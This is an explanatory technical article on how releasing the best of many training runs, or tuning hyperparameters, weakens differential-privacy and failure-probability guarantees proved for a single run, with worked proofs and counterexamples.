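# Selecting one model from many training runs, and what happens to guarantees stated for a single run

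## What a guarantee about one training run says

Training a machine-learning model involves random numbers, so running the same procedure twice on the same data usually gives two different models. Researchers have proved guarantees that limit what a model can reveal about any one person in the training data, and others that limit the chance that a model is faulty. These guarantees are per-run, meaning they describe the output of one run. But developers usually train many times and release the model that scored best or passed a test. Choosing a model by its results is selection, and a per-run guarantee need not hold for the selected model.

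### Where the randomness comes from

Training a neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The procedure then goes through the data in random order, changing the weights a little after each batch of examples. In many procedures, more randomness comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, augmentation, which randomly alters the examples, or parallel hardware, which may add numbers in a varying order and so change the rounding. A seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes most of these random choices. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran each of 186 experiments with 100 different seeds. They treat a model's performance as a distribution and each run as one sample from it.

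In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator many times to separate the sources of variation between runs. They varied the starting weights, the data order, and the noise that this kind of model's training loss adds at every step (which is unrelated to privacy). They scored each run by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The standard deviation of the score across runs was 0.294 when only the starting weights varied, 0.221 when only the data order varied, and 0.336 when only the noise varied. It was 0.438 when all three varied, and 0.047 from hardware effects alone when all three were fixed. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when starting weights and data order both varied,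 0.0076 with starting weights alone, and 0.0072 with data order alone, though each figure is based on only five models.

Runs can also differ in ways the usual score does not show. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that starting weights and data order did not affect accuracy on familiar kinds of data but changed accuracy on unfamiliar kinds, by more than 90% in the extreme case.

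This randomness makes a probabilistic guarantee possible and determines what the guarantee is about. Before a run, the model is a random quantity, and one can prove things about its distribution. After the run, it is one fixed file of weights. Dwork and Roth (2013) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that the probabilities in differential privacy are over the random choices of the mechanism, and that being private is a property of that mechanism. Suppose one procedure ignores its data and outputs random weights, while another memorizes medical records. Both could output the same file by a very unlikely coincidence. Only the first procedure is private, and inspecting the file would not reveal which procedure made it.

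### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of outputs can change when one person's record changes. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's record, but definitions of "differ" vary. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in their practical guide *How to DP-fy ML*, note that some authors add or remove a record while others replace one, and that the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replacement. A "record" may also be a single training example or everything one user contributed. A value of ε therefore means little without these details. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the US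 standards agency's advice on judging such claims.

With δ = 0, the case known as pure differential privacy, setting ε = 1 makes the factor e^ε about 2.72. If some outcome has a 1% chance when Alice's record is in the data, its chance without her record is between 0.37% and 2.72%. The outcome can be anything, such as "the model completes this sentence with Alice's diagnosis" or "the model scores above 90%". An observer who starts out 50% sure that Alice was in the data can end up at most 73% sure, however closely they study the model. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues report that simple database statistics typically use an ε below 1, while deep learning practitioners usually accept any value up to 10.

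The δ is a small additive slack, roughly the chance that the ε bound fails. It needs to be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that publishes each person's record with probability δ satisfies the definition. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that procedure exposes one person on average. Common methods do not fail in that way. With Gaussian noise, for example, a somewhat looser bound still holds when the ε bound fails.

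### Private training and the composition rule

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients of a batch of examples, each gradient being the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on that example, and then takes a small step. DP-SGD works as follows:

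1. It computes a separate gradient for each example in a randomly drawn batch.
2. It clips each gradient: any gradient longer than a limit C shrinks to length C, which caps the influence of a single example.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients, divides by the batch size, and takes the step.

One example can move the sum by at most C, and the noise is of comparable size, so an observer of the step cannot reliably tell whether the example was included. The proof relies on this noise and on the random draw of batches, but not on random starting weights.

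Values such as C, σ, the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each step) are hyperparameters, settings that the developer fixes before training. Developers usually choose them by trying several values and keeping the best, which is one of the main reasons they train many times. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, observe that private training increases the need for this tuning because clipping and noise add more hyperparameters.

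A run of DP-SGD consists of thousands of noisy steps on the same data, and composition is the rule for adding up their privacy losses. Basic composition says that if k independent analyses are each ε-differentially private, then publishing all k results is kε-differentially private. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the short proof. The probability of a list of independent results is the product of their separate probabilities. Moving to a neighbouring dataset changes each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(kε). If the analyses are (ε, δ)-differentially private, their δs also add up.

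Steinke also shows that the basic rule cannot be improved in general. But the example that reaches the limit requires all k noise draws to be positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k). Rules that use a small δ to cover such rare events let ε grow roughly with the square root of k. The difference is large in practice. For a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and a δ of one in a million, Ponomareva and colleagues calculate ε = 1.2 after one pass through the data and 4.95 after 100 passes. Their calculation uses Rényi differential privacy, a version of the definition based on an averaged privacy loss.

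A companion rule, post-processing, says that anything done to a private output without going back to the data adds no privacy loss. Together, the two rules give a crude bound for selection. Suppose we train k times, score the models on a held-out test set (data kept out of training), and release the winner. Publishing all k models would have a privacy loss of at most kε, and picking one of them is post-processing, so releasing only the winner also has a loss of at most kε. The next section gives the proof that the loss can be that large.

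The guarantee for DP-SGD covers the entire sequence of noisy gradients, so it covers all the checkpoints (intermediate models) of a single run together. A developer can save 50 checkpoints of one run and release the one that scores best on held-out data without any additional privacy loss. If the scores come from the training data, the scoring itself adds to the privacy loss.

### Bounds on the chance of a faulty model

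The other guarantee limits the failure probability, which is the chance that one training run produces a model that violates a stated property. An example is "at most 1% of runs produce a model that breaks rule R". A failure probability involves one distribution of outputs, whereas differential privacy compares two, one for each neighbouring dataset.

An influential version comes from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). The user defines a function g that is positive when a model misbehaves, and the designer of the training algorithm a must ensure that

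Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − p,

where p is the failure probability that the user will tolerate. (The original symbol is δ, which has a different meaning in differential privacy.) The user might, for instance, cap a measure of discrimination between two groups. Algorithms of this type go by the name Seldonian, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The method trains a candidate model and then computes a high-confidence upper bound on how far the candidate violates the safety constraint. If the bound is zero or below, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

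Two features of this guarantee matter when someone repeats the training run. First, returning nothing counts as a success, because the bound limits only the chance of returning an unsafe model. An algorithm that returns nothing 95% of the time, a safe model 4% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time meets a 1% bound, although one in five of the models it returns is unsafe. Second, the probability also covers the random sampling of the dataset. Retraining on the same dataset does not draw a new sample, so if the data happen to be misleading, all the runs may fail together. The simpler statement about "1% of runs" holds the data fixed and treats the runs as independent.

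### Four practices

"Training many times and picking one" covers several practices with different consequences. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, analysed three of them for pure differential privacy, and the privacy losses in the first three rows below come from their results. The fourth practice is repeating the test without changing the model.

| Practice | What repeats | When it stops | Privacy cost if each run costs ε |
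|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the best of a fixed number of runs | Training | After k runs, with k set in advance | Up to kε |
| Retraining until one run passes | Training | At the first model to reach a pass threshold set in advance | At most 2ε |
| Releasing the best of a random number of runs | Training | After a number of runs drawn from a chosen distribution and kept secret | At most 3ε |
| Retesting one model until it passes | Testing | At the first pass | None beyond ε, if the test uses no training data |

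A pass threshold is the score that a model must reach on a test before its developer may release it. A developer can reach it by retraining, which produces new models until one passes, or by retesting, which gives the same model new test questions, or samples new answers from it, until it passes by luck. A release note might describe both in the same words, but they cause different problems. Retesting doesn't weaken the privacy of the training run, but it can make a pass on a safety test meaningless.

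Because the privacy losses differ this much, the privacy figure for a single run is not enough to determine how private a release is. Ponomareva and colleagues ask anyone who reports a guarantee to state whether it covers only one training run or also hyperparameter tuning.

### Choosing without looking

Repetition by itself does no damage. Suppose a developer trains k models, picks one by rolling a die, and deletes the rest unseen. Liu and Talwar remark that a candidate chosen uniformly at random is at least as private as the individual candidates, and Papernot and Steinke express the same fact by calling differential privacy "convex". The argument takes one line. Let the runs use procedures M₁ to Mₖ, perhaps with different hyperparameters, each of them (ε, δ)-differentially private, and let wⱼ be the chance of picking run j. Then

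Pr[release from D ∈ S] = Σ wⱼ Pr[Mⱼ(D) ∈ S] ≤ Σ wⱼ (e^ε Pr[Mⱼ(D′) ∈ S] + δ) = e^ε Pr[release from D′ ∈ S] + δ.

The release satisfies the same inequality as a single run. Failure probabilities behave the same way. If every procedure fails at most 1% of the time, then picking one of them blindly and running it also fails at most 1% of the time. The argument depends on the choice being independent of the models, with the same weights wⱼ for D and D′. Choosing by score breaks both conditions, because the scores depend on the models and the models depend on the data.

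A choice is blind only if it doesn't depend on the results of any run. A developer who releases run 17 because the plan named it has chosen blindly. A developer who discards the runs whose training collapsed and then picks at random among the rest has made a selection, even if nobody compares the remaining models' scores. If the developer also publishes the discarded models, the composition rule applies to the whole set.

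The effect of releasing the highest-scoring of several runs is easy to calculate. Papernot and Steinke describe each run by its quantile, its position within the distribution of scores that one run can produce. For a single run, the quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. The best of k independent runs has a quantile below u only if all k runs do, which has probability u^k, so its average quantile is k/(k+1). This is 0.9 for nine runs and 0.99 for 99. A model with a score near the very top of the distribution is about k times as likely to be released as it was to come out of a single run, while a model with an ordinary score is almost never released when k is large.

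Suppose 1% of runs break rule R, and a developer releases the highest-scoring model of 99. If breaking R is unrelated to the score, the released model breaks it 1% of the time, the same as if the developer had picked at random. If the rule-breaking models always score lowest, the released model is practically never one of them. But if they always score highest, perhaps because breaking the rule is a shortcut to a good score, the released model breaks R whenever any of the 99 does, which happens 63% of the time. The per-run bound contains no information about which case holds, so it can only guarantee that the released model breaks R at most 63% of the time.

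## Proofs that releasing the best of a fixed number of runs breaks the guarantee

If each of k runs is ε-differentially private, the composition rule limits the privacy loss from releasing the best one to kε. Papernot and Steinke prove that, for pure differential privacy, the loss can be as high as kε even though the developer publishes only one model. They construct a base algorithm (the procedure that the developer runs repeatedly) for which no smaller bound holds.

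### A counterexample with two outputs

The base algorithm is randomized response, a technique from surveys on sensitive questions. Suppose Alice's answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" in dataset D and "yes" in the neighbouring dataset D′. Each run outputs the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), somewhat above one half, and the false one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), so a single output proves little. Moving from D to D′ swaps these probabilities. Their ratio is e^ε, so one run is ε-differentially private.

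Now let "yes" be the preferred output, playing the part of a high-scoring model. The developer runs the algorithm k times and releases "yes" if it ever appears. The release is "no" only if all k runs output "no". Since the runs are independent,

Pr["no" from D] = (e^ε/(1 + e^ε))^k

Pr["no" from D′] = (1/(1 + e^ε))^k.

The denominators cancel, and the ratio is e^(kε).

With ε = 0.1, a single run outputs "no" with probability 0.525 on D and 0.475 on D′. Twenty runs all output "no" with probability about 2.5 in a million on D and 0.34 in a million on D′. The logarithm of the ratio of these last two probabilities is 2.0, which is 20 times the ε of one run. An observer who starts 50% sure of Alice's answer can be at most 52.5% sure after a single run, but is 88% sure after seeing "no" released from 20 runs.

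An earlier example by Liu and Talwar looks more like hyperparameter tuning. One setting always scores 0.9, and each of K other settings scores either 0.8 or 0.95. These two scores are equally likely on one dataset, but on the neighbouring dataset the probability of 0.8 rises to e^ε/2. The first setting wins only if all the others score 0.8, which has probability 2^(−K) on one dataset and e^(Kε) · 2^(−K) on the other. This privacy loss of Kε occurs even if the developer announces only which setting won and never releases a model.

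### How often the revealing output appears

At ε = 0.1 the counterexample is less alarming than its ratio suggests. Twenty runs almost always produce at least one "yes" whatever Alice answered, so a released "yes" reveals even less about her than a single run would. Pure differential privacy does not reflect this, because it limits the ratio for every output, however rare. If we allow a δ of one in a million, the release satisfies the definition with ε of about 1.5 instead of 2.0. A δ of 2.2 in a million covers the entire difference in output probabilities between the two datasets, even with ε = 0.

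The revealing output becomes common when ε is larger. Its probability on D is (1 + e^(−ε))^(−k), which Papernot and Steinke note is small unless ε is at least of the order of log k. For 20 runs, the formulas above give these figures:

| ε of one run | Chance of releasing "no" from D | Chance of releasing "no" from D′ | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 in a million | 0.34 in a million | 2 |
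| 1 | 1.9 in a thousand | 4 in a trillion | 20 |
| 3 | 38% | 3 in 10^27 | 60 |

An ε of 3 is well within the range that deep learning practitioners accept. A single run with that ε can already raise an observer's confidence about Alice's answer from 50% to 95%. If "no" is released after 20 runs, the observer has practically no doubt about her answer, and this happens more than a third of the time when the dataset is D.

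Papernot and Steinke also modify the example so that the revealing output is common when ε is small. A small ε₀ replaces ε, and a run now outputs "no" with probability e^(−1/k) on D and e^(−ε₀−1/k) on D′. All k runs output "no" with probability e^(−1) on D and e^(−kε₀−1) on D′. For k = 20 and ε₀ = 0.1, these probabilities are 37% and 5%, and the log ratio is again 2.0.

The guarantee for the single run is now weaker. The probabilities of "no" on D and D′ are still within a factor of e^0.1 of each other, but the probability of "yes" is now 4.9% on D and 13.9% on D′, a log ratio of 1.05. So one run is only 1.05-differentially private, and taking the best of 20 roughly doubles the privacy loss instead of multiplying it by 20. Describing the run as having ε = 0.1 would require a δ of about 8.5%, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

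The gap widens with more runs because the log ratio for "yes", about ln(kε₀ + 1), grows slowly. With k = 1,000 and ε₀ = 0.1, a single run has an ε of about 4.6, while the best of 1,000 has a loss of 100. The single run can also keep a reasonable guarantee under Rényi differential privacy, which averages the loss, if ε₀ is small compared with 1/ln k.

Rényi differential privacy doesn't remove the problem in the original counterexample either. The definition has an order λ, and a higher order gives rare, large losses more weight in the average. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 11, one run of randomized response has a Rényi loss of 0.047. For 20 runs, composition gives an upper bound of 0.94, and Papernot and Steinke's lower bound for releasing the best is 0.71, about 15 times the loss of one run. At orders below about 7.4, their lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

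They call the counterexample brittle because it needs a number of runs fixed in advance. If the developer instead draws that number at random and keeps it secret, the privacy loss can fall to (2 + θ)ε for any fixed θ > 0, according to the summary of later work in *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026).

### What a small δ changes

The composition rule's kε is the total privacy loss when every run gives the worst possible result. Steinke treats the privacy loss as a random quantity and shows how much lower the total usually is. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under D′. In randomized response on D, "no" has a loss of +ε and "yes" a loss of −ε. When a developer publishes k independent results, their losses add up.

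A run cannot have a loss of +ε on every output, because each output would then be e^ε times as likely under D as under D′, and the probabilities under D would sum to e^ε instead of 1. Some outputs must therefore have a lower loss, and the average loss of any ε-differentially private run is at most ε²/2. Over k runs, the total loss has an average of at most kε²/2 and a variance of at most kε², so its standard deviation is at most ε√k. The spread grows with the square root of k because positive and negative deviations partly cancel.

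Pure differential privacy must cover the extreme case in which nothing cancels. A positive δ allows us to leave out the far end of the distribution. Steinke proves that k runs with the same ε are together (ε_total, δ)-differentially private with

ε_total = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

The first term is linear in k, but when kε² is small, this term is small and the second term dominates. In the example with 20 runs and ε = 0.1, the total loss has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.45. It reaches its maximum of 2.0 only when all 20 runs output "no", which is the revealing event in the counterexample.

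The formula helps only when there are enough runs. At ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, it becomes better than adding the ε values at 31 runs. For 20 runs it gives 2.45, which is worse than the 2.0 from adding. For 100 runs it gives 5.8 instead of 10, and for 1,000 runs it gives 21.6 instead of 100.

These figures apply to publishing all k results, so they are upper limits on the privacy loss from releasing only the winner. The two-output counterexample does not show that the loss from releasing the winner alone is this large. Papernot and Steinke explain that it is hard to prove the square-root rule tight even for general composition, so their argument does not extend easily to this case.

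Liu and Talwar prove that allowing a δ does not bring the privacy loss back down to ε. In their second example, one setting again always scores 0.9, and each of K others beats it with probability ln(1/δ)/K on one dataset. On the neighbouring dataset, that probability is multiplied by e^(−ε). For large K, the first setting wins with a probability of about δ on the first dataset and δ^(1−ε) on the second. With ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, these probabilities are about one in a million and nearly four in a million. Even after subtracting the permitted δ, the log ratio is about 1, ten times the ε of a single run. In general, the loss is at least of the order of ε · ln(1/δ).

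### Releasing a middling run instead of the best

Liu and Talwar show that releasing the run with the median score also breaks the guarantee, even though the median doesn't depend on extreme results as the best-of-k examples do. Suppose every run produces either model A, with a low score, or model B, with a high score. B appears 55% of the time on D and 45% on D′, so the log ratio for a single run is only 0.2.

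The median of many runs is whichever model appears more often. With 1,001 runs, the developer releases B with a probability of about 99.9% on D and 0.07% on D′. Repeating the training has turned a slight difference between the datasets into near certainty. Allowing a small δ does not help, because the output that reveals the dataset is the usual one. The same construction breaks the guarantee for any other fixed percentile if the chance of B is just above the required share on one dataset and just below it on the other.

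Adding some randomness to the rank is not enough to preserve the guarantee. Liu and Talwar consider a developer who picks a rank at random from the top half and releases the run at that rank. On D′, B makes up about 45% of all runs and therefore about 90% of the top half, so the developer releases A roughly one time in ten. On D, B usually fills the entire top half, so the developer releases A less than one time in 10,000. The choice still depends on the scores because it is restricted to the top half.

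### Leakage through the chosen setting

A developer can also leak information by choosing hyperparameters, even when the released model comes from a new training run. Papernot and Steinke demonstrate this with a support vector machine, a classifier that in two dimensions separates two classes of points with a straight line. Training minimizes

‖w‖² + α · max{0, 1 − y(w · x + b)},

where w and b determine the line, x is a data point and y is its class, +1 or −1. The second term penalizes points that are on the wrong side of the line or too close to it. The regularization weight α sets how much this penalty counts, and it is the only hyperparameter.

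They drew 40 points from two round clusters, one for each class, and found that training accuracy fell as α increased. They then added eight outliers, all at one position near the centre of the positive cluster but labelled as negative. With the outliers present, accuracy was highest at an α of about 8. Someone who knew the other 40 points and learned that tuning had chosen 8 could infer that the outliers were in the data.

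The example is artificial, with synthetic points and two datasets that differ in eight records instead of one. It still implies a violation for a single record if the tuning procedure is deterministic. If the outliers are added one at a time, at least one addition must change the chosen α, because the first and last datasets give different values. The datasets just before and after that addition are neighbours, and the α chosen on one has probability 1 there and 0 on the other, so no finite ε bounds the ratio of the two probabilities.

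Papernot and Steinke acknowledge that hyperparameters carry little information. A choice among 16 values can convey at most four bits, far less than a file of model weights. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a person's record was in the data. Privacy audits attack real tuned models to measure how much they reveal.

Sopa (2025), in *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization*, warns that a search scored on sensitive validation data can also leak information about that data through the configuration it selects. A guarantee that covers only the training data does not protect the people in the validation data.

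### Tuning without privacy and then training once with it

Papernot and Steinke say that developers commonly choose hyperparameters with ordinary training, then use them for one final run with differential privacy. The developer can correctly report the ε of that run, but it does not cover the whole procedure. Let M(h, D) be private training with hyperparameters h on dataset D. The per-run guarantee compares M(h, D) with M(h, D′), using the same h in both.

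Tuning makes the settings a function of the data, h(D). The whole procedure therefore releases M(h(D), D) from one dataset and M(h(D′), D′) from the other. When the two datasets lead to different settings, the guarantee for a single run does not limit how much these releases can differ. If h includes the number of layers, anyone with the model file can read that setting directly, and the noise in the final run does not hide it. Settings that the developer keeps secret can also affect the weights in ways an observer may detect.

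Composition allows a later step to use the output of an earlier one, but both steps must be private. In the version that Steinke proves, the second step must be private for every possible output of the first, and the two steps' privacy-loss bounds add up. Tuning without privacy has no finite bound, so the total privacy loss is not bounded, however small the bound for the final run. The post-processing rule does not help either, because the final run uses the data again.

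Ponomareva and colleagues suggest finding a clipping limit for DP-SGD by trying several values with the noise set to zero, and their tuning recipe begins by finding the best learning rate for non-private training. If a developer does these preliminary runs on public data, the settings do not depend on the private records, and the final run's guarantee remains valid. If the developer uses the private data, the final run's ε does not account for the preliminary runs.

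Tuning without privacy can also produce a worse model. Papernot and Steinke cite earlier experiments in which the best activation function (the formula each unit of the network applies to its input) differed between private and ordinary training.

*DP-HyPO* (2023) describes the privacy loss from tuning as historically overlooked in private machine learning, and *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) describes it as often ignored entirely. A developer can avoid this loss by removing every hyperparameter that needs tuning. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) builds on automatic clipping, which removes the clipping limit as a hyperparameter, and tries to remove the learning rate as well, so that a developer needs only one private run.

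## Proofs that a random number of runs limits the privacy cost

Releasing the best of k runs can multiply the ε of a single run by k when k is fixed in advance. Liu and Talwar proved that if the number of runs is random, the total is only two or three times the ε of a single run, however many runs there are. They analysed one procedure that retrains until a model reaches a pass threshold, and another that stops after a random number of runs and releases the best model so far.

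### Retraining until a run passes

Suppose a developer sets a pass threshold before looking at the data and then retrains, with fresh random numbers each time, until a model reaches it.

Let r be the chance that a single run produces a particular passing model x, and let s be the chance that a single run produces any passing model. The developer releases x after the first run with probability r, after the second with probability (1 − s)r, after the third with probability (1 − s)²r, and so on. The total is

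Pr[release x] = r + (1 − s)r + (1 − s)²r + … = r/s.

The released model therefore has the distribution of a single run restricted to models that pass. On a neighbouring dataset the two chances are r′ and s′. If each run is ε-differentially private, r is at most e^ε times r′, and s′ is at most e^ε times s. The ratio of r/s to r′/s′ is then at most e^(2ε), so the whole procedure is 2ε-differentially private. This bound does not depend on the number of runs or on how often a run passes.

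An example from Papernot and Steinke shows how both factors can act at once. A run produces model x, model y or a failure, and only x and y pass. With numbers chosen to give a single run an ε of 3, the chances are:

| | Model x | Model y | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run on D | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| One run on D′ | 0.025% | 10% | 90% |
| Release from D | 50% | 50% | – |
| Release from D′ | 0.25% | 99.75% | – |

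Model x is 20 times as likely on D as on D′, a log ratio of 3. A run on D is also about a tenth as likely to pass, so discarding the failures raises the probability of x about ten times as much on D as on D′. The released model is therefore about 200 times as likely to be x on D as on D′, a log ratio of 5.3.

A developer who sets the threshold too high may never finish. Liu and Talwar deal with this by adding a small chance γ of giving up after each failed run, and a maximum number of runs T. The guarantee becomes 2ε + ε₀, where ε₀ is the small extra privacy loss from capping the number of runs, and T must be at least about ln(2/ε₀)/γ. If γ = 0.1%, ε₀ = 0.01 and 10% of runs pass, the developer needs about ten runs on average and ends up without a model at most 0.9% of the time, but has to be prepared to train up to 5,299 times. The guarantee also covers the case where the developer gives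 up, which an observer can see.

Lowering the threshold after repeated failures is not safe. Liu and Talwar consider a developer who, instead of giving up with probability γ, lowers the threshold by one step. Suppose every model scores either 0 or 1. The developer releases a model with score 0 only after going through every step without seeing a 1. The probability of this is a product of one factor per step, and each factor differs between D and D′. The privacy loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, much as it does for a fixed number of runs.

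### Stopping at random and releasing the best

Developers often don't know in advance what score is achievable, so Liu and Talwar also give a version without a threshold. After each run, the developer stops with probability γ and releases the highest-scoring model so far. The number of runs therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/γ.

The proof that this raises the privacy parameter to at most 3ε uses an exact formula for the chance of each output. Let r again be the chance that one run produces model x, and let b be the chance that one run produces a better model. (A fixed rule breaks ties, so every other model is either better or worse than x.) After j runs, x is the best if at least one run produced it and none produced a better model. The chance that no run produced a better model is (1 − b)^j, and the chance that every run produced a worse one is (1 − b − r)^j. The chance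 that x is the best after j runs is therefore (1 − b)^j − (1 − b − r)^j.

The developer makes exactly j runs with probability γ(1 − γ)^(j−1). Weighting the difference by this probability and adding over all j gives two geometric series, and their sum simplifies to

Pr[release x] = γr / [(γ + (1 − γ)b) · (γ + (1 − γ)(b + r))].

The three quantities that depend on the data, r, b and b + r, are each the probability of some event in a single run, so each changes by a factor of at most e^ε between neighbouring datasets. Mixing in the constant γ can only reduce the change. In the worst case, r moves in one direction while b and b + r move in the other, and the three factors multiply to e^(3ε).

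The extra ε compared with retraining until a model passes a fixed threshold arises because the score a model has to beat now depends on the other runs. With a fixed threshold, the analysis involves one normalizing probability, the chance that a run passes. Without one, it involves both the chance that a run produces a better model and the chance that it produces one at least as good.

This procedure also has no upper limit on the number of runs. Liu and Talwar prove that adding a suitable limit, and releasing the best model when it is reached, raises the bound on privacy loss only to 3ε + 3ε₀. For an average of 20 runs and ε₀ = 0.01, their formula gives a limit of 277 runs.

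### The randomized-response example again

The counterexample for a fixed number of runs used randomized response. Each run outputs Alice's true answer slightly more often than the false one, and the developer prefers "yes". With ε = 0.1, 20 runs gave a log ratio of 2.0 for the output "no". If the number of runs instead follows a geometric distribution with mean 20, then γ = 0.05.

The developer releases "no" only if every run outputs "no". If each run outputs "no" with probability q, the developer releases "no" with probability γq/(1 − (1 − γ)q). This probability is 5.24% on D, where q is 0.525, and 4.33% on D′, where q is 0.475. The log of their ratio is 0.19.

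An observer who starts out 50% sure of Alice's answer is 54.7% sure after seeing "no", compared with 88% when the number of runs was exactly 20. When the developer always trains 20 times, "no" can only mean that all 20 runs agreed, which is strong evidence. It is weaker evidence when the number of runs is random, because "no" then usually means that there were very few runs. Given a release of "no" from D, there is a 50% chance that the developer trained only once, and the average number of runs is two.

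The log ratio is below the bound of 0.3 because "no" is the worst possible output, so every run is at least as good as "no" on both datasets. This makes b + r equal to 1, and one of the three factors disappears. In this example, the loss stays below 0.2 no matter how large the average number of runs is. If the number of runs were fixed at 1,000, the loss would be 100.

At larger ε the relative improvement is just as large, but doubling an ε that already gives weak protection leaves very little. With ε = 3 and an average of 20 runs, the developer releases "no" 50% of the time from D and 0.25% of the time from D′. The log ratio is 5.3, compared with 60 for exactly 20 runs, but an observer who sees "no" still becomes 99.5% sure of Alice's answer, up from 95% after a single run.

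### What has to stay secret

Liu and Talwar assume that an adversary sees only the final output, so the number of runs must remain secret. If the developer announces that the random draw was 20, the analysis for a fixed number of runs applies again, and the log ratio for "no" returns to 2.0. Since the draw has no upper limit, no finite ε covers a procedure that always publishes it.

The same applies to retraining until a pass. The chance of releasing x after exactly j runs is (1 − s)^(j−1)r, a product of j probabilities, so it can change by a factor of up to e^(jε). A long string of failures shows that passing is rare on this dataset. Someone could unintentionally disclose the count by sharing a training log, a compute bill or an energy figure.

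The developer also has to accept the number of runs drawn. With a mean of 20, there is a 5% chance of stopping after one run, and the resulting model may be poor. A developer who rejects that model and repeats the procedure has run two private procedures and chosen between them, which the 3ε bound does not cover.

The number of runs can also be fixed if the developer selects the model with enough randomness. An older method by Gupta and colleagues, which Liu and Talwar reanalyse, trains a fixed number of models N and needs a known threshold. In the simplest version, the developer collects all the models that pass the threshold, adds 1 + 1/γ dummy entries, and draws one item at random. If the item is a dummy, the developer releases no model. For γ below one quarter, the privacy loss is at most 2ε + 8γ. The developer can publish N but not the number of models that passed.

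The dummies hide small changes in the number of passing models, but it takes many runs to make drawing a dummy unlikely. With γ = 0.01 there are 101 dummies. If 10% of runs pass, 1,000 runs give about 100 real candidates, so the draw produces a dummy about half the time. Reducing this to about 9% takes 10,000 runs.

Liu and Talwar also protect the people in the validation data by adding random noise to every score before comparing models. If the score is an accuracy over n validation examples, changing one example moves it by at most 1/n. Adding Laplace noise (which has a sharp peak and exponential tails) of scale 1/(nε₂) therefore makes each score ε₂-differentially private for the validation set, and the privacy loss to those people from the whole selection is two or three times ε₂. With 1,000 examples and ε₂ = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

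All these proofs assume independent runs of one base algorithm. To tune hyperparameters by random search, the developer picks a setting at random before each run, and the proofs count that pick as part of the run. The proofs don't cover searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and Papernot and Steinke note that such methods need further analysis.

### Other distributions for the number of runs

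Papernot and Steinke generalized the result for random stopping by asking which distributions of the number of runs K give good privacy. Their main family is the truncated negative binomial distribution, which has two parameters: γ between 0 and 1, and η greater than −1. For η other than 0,

Pr[K = k] = (1 − γ)^k / (γ^(−η) − 1) · η(η + 1)…(η + k − 1)/k!

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Setting η = 1 gives the geometric distribution. At η = 0 the formula turns into the logarithmic distribution, Pr[K = k] = (1 − γ)^k/(k · ln(1/γ)).

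If each run is ε-differentially private, releasing the best of K runs is (2 + η)ε-differentially private. The bound is 3ε for the geometric distribution (η = 1), as before, and 2ε for the logarithmic distribution (η = 0). The parameter γ sets the average number of runs and does not affect the bound.

The proof uses the function f(u) = E[u^K], the average of u^K over the random number of runs. If one run has probability u of being no better than some model, then f(u) is the probability that all the runs are no better. The chance of releasing x is therefore f(1 − b) − f(1 − b − r), with b and r as above. This equals r times the average slope of f between those two points. For the truncated negative binomial, the slope at u is a constant multiplied by

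(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − u))^(−(1+η)).

Here 1 − u is again the probability of an event in a single run, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With the power applied, that factor is at most e^((1+η)ε). The factor r adds another ε to the exponent, for a total of (2 + η)ε.

A fixed number of runs does badly in this analysis because its slope, k · u^(k−1), changes very steeply. For the slope to change gently, the number of runs must vary widely, so that it is often small and sometimes very large. Papernot and Steinke found this wide variation an obstacle in practice. For η of 1 or less, the most likely number of runs is one.

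The cost of that spread is easy to underestimate when comparing only the privacy bounds. Suppose there are 100 hyperparameter settings, exactly one of them is good, and each run tries a random setting. The developer wants a 90% chance of trying the good one at least once. The function f gives the average number of runs this takes:

| Number of runs | Average needed | Privacy bound |
|---|---|---|
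| Fixed | 230 | 230ε |
| η = 2 | About 430 | 4ε |
| η = 1 (geometric) | 891 | 3ε |
| η = 0.5 | About 4,100 | 2.5ε |
| η = 0 (logarithmic) | About 2 × 10^18 | 2ε |
| η = −0.5 | Impossible | 1.5ε |

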